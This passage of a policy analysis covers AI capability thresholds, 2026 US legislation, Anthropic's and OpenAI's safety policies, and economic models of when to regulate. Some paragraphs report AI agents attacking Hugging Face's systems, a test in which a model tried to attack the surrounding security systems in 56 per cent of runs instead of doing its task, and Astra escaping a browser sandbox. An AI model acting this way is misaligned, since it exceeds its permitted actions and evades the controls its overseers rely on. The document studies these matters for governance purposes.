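The incidents of summer 2026 partly test both claims. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that within a week of Hugging Face disclosing an attack on its systems, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill for testing advanced models before release, and two House members introduced a kill-switch bill. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the same week, but their draft predated the attack.

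Proposals became harsher in September. On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to permanently ban "superintelligence". Their definition, given in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), includes systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. That would be much harder to apply than a compute threshold, since someone would have to decide when a model had matched a human. Later that month, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and several company leaders endorsed a slower pace of development. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Senator Josh Hawley then proposed letting prosecutors charge companies that know their agents are capable of crimes and fail to build reasonable safeguards. Florida went to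 court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

Congress passed none of these bills. The House had one week of work left before the midterm elections, and Kennedy said that an AI bill "would be impossible" before them and probably also in the weeks after (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). He had tried to pass his own by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can stop. Paul blocked it and proposed a committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Another Republican objection blocked a safety bill from Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). By September 29, talks between Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a bipartisan bill had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Legislative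 time was scarce, but an earlier threshold law hadn't used it up, since Congress had never passed one.

The White House moved towards voluntary measures. Trump, who had called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", signed an accord with six technology companies on September 29. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a committee of the board. The companies agreed only that it might make sense "over time" to turn these into law. "They're going to police themselves," Trump said, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). In October he set up a task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, and the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents and their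 safeguards.

Some of the proposals after the shock were therefore as harsh and badly designed as feared, but none of those became federal law. This is a weak test of the fear, because the incidents caused no known deaths and a real catastrophe might have overcome the objections of a few senators. California's experience is closer to that of the drug law. In 2025, well before the attack, legislators had introduced both of the auditing bills that Newsom signed in September, so they had texts ready when the public began paying attention.

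Public concern had not faded by the end of the year. Lau and colleagues report that in a November NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The question combined fears about dangerous AI with anger over electricity bills, so it does not measure support for rules on advanced models. Four months is also short compared with the years that validation may take. In the new Congress, Trahan may pursue a stricter version of the FRONTIER Act, with wider incident reporting and new audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

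## Provisional thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

While Congress debated bills, the largest AI developers were already applying capability thresholds they had written themselves. They also lacked validated measures, and they had models to release. Several times since May 2025, a company's tests have failed to show whether a new model had crossed one of its thresholds, and its staff have had to decide whether it would be worse to wrongly assume that the model had crossed it or to wrongly assume that it had not.

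### How an if-then commitment works

In an if-then commitment, a company names a dangerous capability, explains how it will test models for that capability, and lists the safeguards it will add if a model has it. Anthropic (2026) describes its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy in these terms. For example, if a model's biology capabilities could help someone make a dangerous weapon, the company would have to add stricter protections against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic grouped the protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

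The company also needs a rule about when to test. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from October 2024 Anthropic planned a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or six months' worth of improvements made after training had accumulated. Anthropic was using compute to decide when to look more closely, which is roughly how Heim and Koessler want governments to use it.

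In the precautionary version of the commitment, a company adds the safeguards unless it can rule out the capability. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model could help with a weapon. A company that adds the safeguards unless the chance is below 5 per cent would add them to this model, while one that waits until the capability is more likely than not would release it without them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets such a percentage in its policy, so staff decide what counts as ruling out a capability.

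Anthropic moved towards this version in October 2024, when it stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required its staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. If they could not, the safeguards applied. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand, which would be an even greater problem for a legislature.

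### The first precautionary designations

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In one trial, people using the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people with only the internet. Unlike with earlier models, Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 was over the threshold, though it had not concluded that it was. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the protections include classifiers that block dangerous content, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls.

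OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. High in biology means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and run code by itself, as High, although the company had no definitive evidence that the system could give such help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold, the company had set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and tighter security.

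In February 2026 OpenAI again applied the High designation as a precaution, this time in cybersecurity, to a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI did not have proof that the model had reached that level, which roughly means that a model could automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable software flaws.

The risk in biology remains uncertain. In February 2026 Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests could not show that the risk was high either. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which Anthropic had supported, had not settled the question.

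Anthropic could protect its own models as a precaution, on suspicion alone, but it had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It concluded that its uncertainty made "a weak external case".

Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds in this field. CB-1 covers significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, and the company plans to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections at this threshold. CB-2 covers novel weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. At CB-2, Anthropic would extend protections of at least the same strength to more kinds of use, but it lists security against the strongest attackers only as a recommendation to the industry. Crossing CB-2 would therefore change less than the difference in danger suggests.

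### Astra's path from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a precautionary designation that later tests confirmed. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. It isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored its reasoning for risky actions, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

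Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the definition. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training. It built a new version of the test using 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account.

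This is stronger evidence than the companies have had in biology, because evaluators can run an attack and see whether it works. Interpreting it still requires judgement, because OpenAI's definition requires "many" critical systems and OpenAI described successes against one browser and one operating system.

The precaution mattered most during those 25 days. A model that can break into computers may do so while its developer is still training or testing it, as OpenAI's agents had shown at Hugging Face in July. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it could have continued training and testing without the new controls. But the threshold wasn't the only reason for OpenAI's caution. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards. OpenAI also paused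 some training for two weeks after the attack, and it didn't restart the large run it had held back until August 28.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after the Critical designation. The framework allowed this because the company judged that its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI relied on separate classifiers and monitoring to catch what Astra did not refuse. Another test was designed to induce the models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

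OpenAI chose all these tests and decided what results were good enough. It also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could block ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to security.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separated what the company would do regardless of what its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Earlier versions had presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, read that commitment as an implied promise to pause, which they note the new version removed.

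Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In one, it has or will soon have a model that could dramatically speed up research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the other, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not matched their safeguards. Neither covers the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies have similarly capable models and at least one has weak safeguards. An April revision added that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but the decision remains with the company.

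Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections but moved a higher security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing a model, into its recommendations for the industry. In exchange, it promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals, on which it would grade its own progress. The reports would cover internal models if those models pose significant additional risks.

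Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy: the ambiguity of the tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future safeguards that no company could provide alone. It also argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. Williams and Freund report another justification, that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold because crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

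Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people believed. The 2023 version of its policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version extended this to cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that people could easily think the company was binding itself, although it had always been able to revise the policy.

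Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance, but says it broke promises people had relied on and made future agreements between companies and governments harder. In a second essay on version 3.0, he calls the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive because they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding similar reports.

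### Healthy revision or an easily loosened rule

Anthropic changed both how it measures some capabilities and what happens when a model has them. Revising a definition can be a reasonable response to better knowledge. But Anthropic changed its pledge to pause mainly because keeping it might put the company behind its competitors, which has no bearing on whether a model is dangerous. The collective action problem may be real, as Williams and Freund believe, but a voluntary threshold that companies relax under competitive pressure offers little protection when competition is the source of the risk.

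The dates of several revisions add to the suspicion. Anthropic lists them on its policy page and in the changelog.

| Revision | Change | Nearby event |
|---|---|---|
| May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop any sophisticated insider | Anthropic activates ASL-3 later that month |
| February 24, 2026 | The threshold for automating an entry-level AI researcher disappears | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic says ruling it out is "becoming increasingly difficult" |
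| July 8, 2026 | The threshold for automated AI research is not met unless overall progress is speeding up | METR later finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by July 15 |

A less suspicious explanation is that staff study a definition most carefully when they are about to apply it, so they find its flaws then. Anthropic said it made the 2025 change because the main danger came from many users getting past the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model.

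Other revisions were mixed or made the policy stricter. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold, which had covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams. The new version raised the capability required, since a model must now be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, but lowered the harm required, which no longer has to go far beyond that of COVID-19. In April Anthropic had given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

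The voluntary goals have also produced some work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company completed an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical safeguards. The goal was for the system to match everyone in the company's reward programme for outside testers, and Anthropic judged that it did.

### The research threshold in November 2026

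Anthropic soon had to apply one of the revised thresholds. Version 3.0 defined dangerous automation of AI research as a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity is easier, because twice the input need not give twice the progress. If a normal year brings a threefold increase in compute and a threefold improvement in methods, for a combined ninefold gain, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

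By July, Anthropic would cross the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation, with further acceleration likely.

Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. It adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

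According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors in a November 10 filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the earlier one concerned only that model.

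This was a new kind of precautionary decision because Anthropic acted on a forecast. Acting on a forecast makes sense for a danger that grows quickly, because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. It also makes the decision harder to check. METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen, and Zinner notes that the filing omits the names of the future models and the amount of acceleration the company expects. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who defended the redactions on the grounds that more detail could help other companies go faster.

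Crossing the threshold activates company plans that include ambitious security research, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, and centralised logs of AI development that AI systems search for threats. It does not require a pause. The policy before February required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. The current policy only recommends that the industry make a strong argument of this kind, at the higher threshold. Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and the implications.

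### What public law can learn from the companies

Company practice is good evidence that provisional capability thresholds are feasible. Anthropic found that it could implement ASL-3 at reasonable cost, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks. These frameworks helped shape AI laws in California and New York and the EU's Code of Practice. Developers can also act before they have proof that a model has crossed a threshold, which weakens the claim that an inconclusive test is useless.

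These policies are poor evidence that a provisional threshold would hold when compliance is expensive. The companies write the definitions, run most of the tests and decide whether their own safeguards are sufficient. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework", because its policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. The cases since 2025 also come from developers that chose to be cautious. A company that voluntarily adopts a precautionary designation might go to court if a regulator imposed the same one, especially if it meant losing months of sales.

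The incentive that Anthropic described in its old policy would apply to a statute too. If a law attached heavy duties to a threshold and let developers decide whether they had crossed it, they would have a reason to keep finding that they had not. A legislature that copied the precautionary rule would need to put the burden of proof on the developer and let someone else judge whether the developer had met it. The EU's presumption of systemic risk already works roughly this way, with training compute as the trigger.

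The other large difference is that companies can revise their policies faster than legislatures can amend statutes. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and two of those revisions reworded the research threshold. A statute with the February wording would probably still contain it, unless an agency could update it. But a legislature's slowness also has an advantage, because a developer that wanted to remove a legal duty would have to persuade elected officials in public, whereas Anthropic's board could drop the pledge to pause after consulting the company's trust.

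California's law on safety frameworks combines the two approaches. A company can change its framework, but it has to publish the new version and justify any material change. The state can penalise the company for breaking the version in force. Anthropic meets these requirements through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so the law gives the state less control over Anthropic's voluntary policy than it might seem.

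## Weighing an early trigger against waiting

Legislators can't reword a definition every few months as a company can, so when they adopt a provisional threshold, they have to guess how long it will last. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how the choice between acting early and waiting depends on that guess and on the quality of the crude rule, and which facts would change the answer.

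### A simple model

Suppose unregulated AI would cause the same expected harm each year. A legislature can adopt a crude rule now and replace it once researchers have validated a better measure, or it can wait for that measure before regulating.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| H | Expected harm per year with no rule | 100 |
| s | Share of that harm the crude rule prevents | 0.2 |
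| v | Share a validated rule prevents | 0.6 |
| T | Years until a validated rule is ready, if there is no early rule | 4 |
| m | Years by which an early rule shortens that wait | 1 |
| q | Probability that the early rule delays its own replacement | 0.5 |
| D | Length of that delay in years | 5 |
| c | Yearly cost of either rule | 5 |

If the legislature waits, it prevents nothing for T years and vH a year after that. If it acts now, the crude rule prevents sH a year for T − m years. The validated rule then starts m years sooner than it would have, and each of those years is worth vH. With probability q, however, the crude rule stays in place for another D years, and each of those years loses (v − s)H of protection. The legislature also bears the cost of regulation for T more years than if it had waited. The early rule's net gain is therefore:

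H[s(T − m) + vm − q(v − s)D] − cT

With the values in the table, this comes to:

100 × [0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 5] − 5 × 4 = 100 × 0.2 − 20 = 0

The two courses break even. If the probability of delay is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the early rule gains 50. If it stays at 0.5 but officials learn nothing from the early rule (m = 0), the early rule loses 40.

Rearranging the formula makes it easier to see why:

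T(sH − c) + H(v − s)(m − qD)

T(sH − c) is the value of the crude rule during the wait, which is 4 × 15 = 60 in the example. H(v − s)(m − qD) is the effect of changing the date of the better rule. An early rule brings that date forward by one year but also delays it by an average of two and a half years. Each year of change is worth 40, so the effect is −60.

A year of faster learning therefore offsets one expected year of delay. If m is at least as large as qD, an early rule is worthwhile whenever the harm it prevents exceeds the burden it imposes. If D is seven years, roughly as long as the American export controls kept an outdated measure of computer speed, the net result in the example is a loss of 40.

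The comparison also depends on how long validation takes. The early rule gains 60 if validation takes eight years instead of four, and loses 30 if it takes two. People who expect researchers to have a good measure soon should therefore be more willing to wait for it. Delaying its adoption should be less of a concern for those who doubt that any measure will stay valid for long.

### Backlash and blocked rules

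Suppose an early rule also has a probability b of provoking a backlash that leaves no rules in place for B years. If a validated rule would otherwise have been in force, the expected loss is bvHB. With b = 0.1 and B = 4, that is 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 × 4 = 24. In the case where q is 0.25 and the early rule gains 50, the probability of a backlash would have to be about 21 per cent to cancel the gain.

This slightly overstates the loss, because a government without rules also saves the expense of running them. If the backlash came while only the crude rule was in force, the loss would be 20 rather than 60 for each year without rules.

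Waiting also has a political risk. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes regulation as a race in which policymakers try to learn what to do before the industry becomes strong enough to stop them. Its example is the cryptocurrency industry, which used the high valuations of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. If waiting gives the industry a probability r of blocking the validated rule for R years, the early rule's side of the calculation gains rvHR. This term has the same form as the backlash term, and the two cancel when their probabilities and durations are equal.

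Callander gives an argument but no data, so his paper can't be used to estimate r. He also warns that established firms lobby for standards that suit their technical approach, which would raise both q and r. A company that had arranged its business around a compute threshold might oppose replacing it with a better measure. His remedies include giving an agency authority over AI before the industry grows. This wouldn't itself set a threshold, but the agency would need one as soon as it had to decide which developers to examine.

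### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that harm stays at 100 a year. If harm instead starts at 100 and grows by half each year, a delay in the fifth or eighth year allows far more harm than the crude rule can prevent in the first three. With q at 0.25, the gain of 50 becomes a loss of about 168. But legislators who see harm rising that fast would probably replace a bad rule sooner, which would reduce D.

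The formula also keeps the crude rule's share, s, fixed at 0.2, even though better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less and less compute. If s fell during the wait, the early rule would be worth less and a long delay would do more damage.

H is an average, so very different dangers can have the same H. A certain loss of 100 a year and a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing 10,000 both give H = 100. Most governments would pay more to avoid the second, and would learn less about it from a few years without a loss. The crude rule might also prevent many small harms but miss the one disaster that makes up most of H.

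The formula's largest omission is that some harms are permanent. It treats a year without protection as a fixed loss that does not carry into later years. But if a model helps someone start a pandemic, or if dangerous software spreads too widely to be recalled, a later rule cannot undo the damage.

### Option value

Economists use the term *option value* for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company wants to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone can then copy the model, so nobody can recall it. Publishing is worth 10 this year. There is an 80 per cent chance that the model is harmless and worth another 40 in later years, and a 20 per cent chance that it is dangerous and does 100 in harm over that time.

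Publish now: 10 + 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 22

Wait a year, then publish only if harmless: 0.8 × 40 = 32

Publishing now has a positive expected value, but waiting is better by 10, because the company gives up 10 this year and avoids an expected loss of 20. If the company could withdraw the model as soon as the danger became clear, publishing now would be worth 10 + 32 = 42, and waiting would be a mistake.

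The same numbers could apply to a new law. Suppose it is worth 10 this year, will probably be worth another 40 later, and has a 20 per cent chance of being badly aimed and doing 100 worth of harm. If legislators can never repeal it, they should wait a year to find out whether it is badly aimed. If they can repeal it easily, they should adopt it now. Irreversibility is therefore a reason for caution about both the technology and its regulation.

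Which reason is stronger depends on whether the rule or the harm is harder to undo. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, but nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Knowledge is just as hard to take back, which is why *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an economic model of research under uncertainty, treats research and development as irreversible. For a light reporting duty, permanent harm seems the more serious concern. The comparison is closer for a ban, because a ban that outlasts its purpose can also cause lasting losses, for example by delaying medical advances for years.

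Waiting was worthwhile in the example only because someone would learn by the end of the year whether the model was dangerous. If nobody learned anything, the company would face the same gamble a year later, worth 12 instead of 22. People who recommend waiting therefore need to explain how anyone will learn more in the meantime.

### Economic models of when to hold back

Economists who study the timing of regulation disagree mainly about how people learn. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have already switched cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability, and the longer people go without seeing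 a disaster, the more confident they become that none is coming.

In this setting it is best to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least harm. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, an average of 20 years before any disaster appears, and a 50 per cent chance that a sector cannot switch back. They set damage at one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

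Faster improvement in a technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly only when the potential damage is large. Faster improvement increases the damage a disaster would cause, and a short delay gives up little when most of the benefit lies far in the future. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

Under their learning rule and with their numbers, four years without a disaster lower its probability from 20 per cent to about 17, and 20 years lower it only to about 8. On these assumptions, a government that waited four years would know little more than when it started, unless researchers had found other evidence.

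Firms in this economy adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is a "regulatory sandbox" that lets low-damage sectors use the technology freely and keeps it out of the others until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, if every sector gains equally from the technology and faces the same chance of being unable to switch back, some policy of this kind is always better than leaving firms alone. The sandbox is an early trigger with an expiry date, but it depends on how a sector uses AI, and regulators need at least a rough idea of the damage in each sector to set it.

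Acemoglu and Lensman caution that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, including that people judge a risk only by its average harm and that learning happens at the same speed however widely the technology spreads. They also leave out rules that are hard to remove. The paper is therefore a better guide to how fast a technology should spread than to whether a legislature should adopt a compute threshold.

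Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about how people learn of harm. He calls the earlier assumption "lab learning", because people can discover the harm without using the technology. In his own model, they discover it only through use, and wider use makes discovery more likely. If a government can also reverse adoption, it should speed up adoption to find out whether the technology is harmful.

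Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it proves harmful, damage of 5, and that a benefit in the second period is worth 0.9 of one in the first. Without learning, the planner in Gans's model would adopt AI only if the probability of harm were below 20 per cent. If full adoption in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful in time to stop, the planner would adopt it at a probability of up to about 32 per cent.

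When adoption is irreversible, the result depends on the planner's initial view of AI. A planner who expects AI to be worthwhile should slow adoption, while a pessimistic one may have reason to try a small amount to learn.

Both kinds of learning occur in AI. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial is lab learning, since nobody had to release a dangerous model to run it. Gans's version, learning by use, fits harms that depend on how people respond, such as the effect of chatbots on students' motivation, which a laboratory trial would probably miss. He developed it for harms like job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and notes that these have precedents in earlier waves of technology. It is a poor guide to mass-casualty risks, because the catastrophe could have to happen before anyone learned from it.

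*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology. The firm gains more than society does from success or suffers less from failure, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the technology may scale in each period, which the regulator adjusts as information comes in.

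The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose using its own information, which is poorer than the firm's. A firm that learns good news still cannot exceed the cap. A firm stays below the cap because holding back may prove valuable if bad news arrives later, and society also benefits from that restraint. Among policies with this guarantee, the cap is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon partway through.

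This comes closer to the choice about thresholds, because a cap on scale requires a measure of it, and training compute is an obvious candidate. But Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator can revise the cap in every period and enforce it perfectly. In the simple model's terms, q is zero. Their result strongly supports letting an agency adjust a threshold, but it has little bearing on one that only a legislature can change.

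### Radical optionality

The third course is to build capacity while imposing few duties. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) defends it in detail, arguing that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and spend freely on the ability to regulate well later. In *Import AI 456*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, presented the essay as a "third way" between regulating and not regulating. Anthropic would be subject to the duties the essay recommends.

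The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will bring a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the systems exist.

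The case against simply waiting depends mostly on the fourth assumption. If a government could hire experts and set up secure reporting within a few weeks of an emergency, it would have little reason to begin now. The slow start in most EU member states suggests that governments need longer than that.

Winter and Bullock recommend a long list of measures, only some of which require a government to decide which developers a rule covers.

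| Measure | Does it need a threshold? |
|---|---|
| Confidential reports to government, published safety frameworks and, later, audits | Yes |
| Government and independent evaluations of models | Only if they are compulsory |
| Protection for employees who report serious dangers | Not if it covers every company |
| Sharing safety information among companies, agencies and allies | No |
| Voluntary standards for protecting models from theft | No |
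| Better pay and faster hiring for technical staff | No |
| No blanket federal override of state AI laws | No |

They claim that these measures would impose "only negligible burdens" on AI companies and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Their best example is the reporting rule the Department of Commerce proposed under Biden. By their account, it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They add that no affected company objected to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic wanted changes to the content and frequency of the reports.

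That estimate covers sending the report but not producing its contents. Under the proposed rule, companies would have to report the results of safety tests and how they protected their models. A company that already had this information would spend little more, but others would have to do the work first. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that audits are "not quite as light-touch" as reports, so "negligible" fits some of their measures better than others.

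They are less careful about the burden on the government. They want it to spend an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital", and argue that a 5 per cent chance of some benefit would justify the money many times over. With stakes that large, almost any programme would pass that test, and political capital is harder to replace than money.

Winter and Bullock argue that people who want stricter rules should support these measures too, because reports and trained officials would make a strict rule work better, and treaties or moratoriums have no realistic chance of passing soon. This argument is persuasive as long as the light measures don't become a reason not to adopt stricter ones.

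Giving the government more capacity also gives it more power. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers off their list partly because of the American government's dispute with Anthropic. They think officials punished the company over a contract negotiation by misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. They would rely on elected officials for oversight, but elected officials were part of the problem in that dispute.

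### Whether optionality needs a threshold

Winter and Bullock treat reporting as a high priority, and a government cannot require reports without deciding who must file them. They accept that laws need a definition of a "frontier model", but they want an agency to write it and update it regularly, because a fixed compute threshold in a statute would soon be obsolete.

Their example is the $100 million cost threshold in California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, R1, built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have lowered the threshold, while legislators would have needed to pass a new bill.

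An agency might name the companies it wants to regulate instead of setting a numerical threshold. If only about five are at the frontier, an official could write to each of them. But the official would still need some criterion for identifying a sixth, and a company that rose as quickly as DeepSeek might not be on the list. Naming companies also makes it easier for a government to target one it dislikes. A published number limits that discretion, which should appeal to anyone who shares Winter and Bullock's worry about the abuse of power.

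Radical optionality therefore still uses a crude threshold for reporting, but tries to limit the harm from mistakes by keeping the duty light and the number easy to change. In the simple model, if a government used an agency to cut the possible delay from five years to one and changed nothing else, the break-even case would become a gain of 80. That assumes the agency uses its power, which the European Commission has so far not done with its compute threshold. Winter and Bullock also note that the US Supreme Court has been limiting how much rulemaking Congress can hand to agencies.

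### Three duties under the same threshold

The simple model treats the crude rule as one thing, but a legislature can attach very different duties to the same number of operations. To compare them, let k be the yearly cost of the early duty, and keep c = 5 for the validated rule. The early duty is worth e = sH − k a year, and the validated rule is worth w = vH − c. The net gain from acting early becomes:

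eT + (w − e)(m − qD)

When k equals c, this formula is the same as the earlier one. The table applies it to a duty to report, a duty to evaluate each model, and a ban on releasing any model above the threshold. All the values are invented. T, v and D stay at 4, 0.6 and 5, and the gains are rounded.

| Duty | s | k | m | q | Gain if H = 100 | Gain if H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.03 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 35 | 399 |
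| Evaluate | 0.15 | 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 29 | 468 |
| Ban release | 0.4 | 45 | −1 | 0.5 | −230 | 580 |

A reporting duty prevents little harm directly, but its cost is low, and a better rule can replace or supplement it. A ban prevents much more harm but also blocks the benefits of harmless models, which is why its cost is 45. Its m is negative because people learn more slowly about models that nobody is allowed to use, as Gans would expect. The ban is also the hardest to replace, since an official who lifts it will take the blame for any harm that follows.

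When expected harm (H) is 100 a year, reporting is the best of the three duties and a ban is far worse than waiting. When H is 1,000, the ban is the best of the three and reporting is the worst. On these numbers, reporting is best if H is below about 170, evaluation is best between there and about 730, and a ban is best above that. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore favor different duties because they disagree about the size of the danger.

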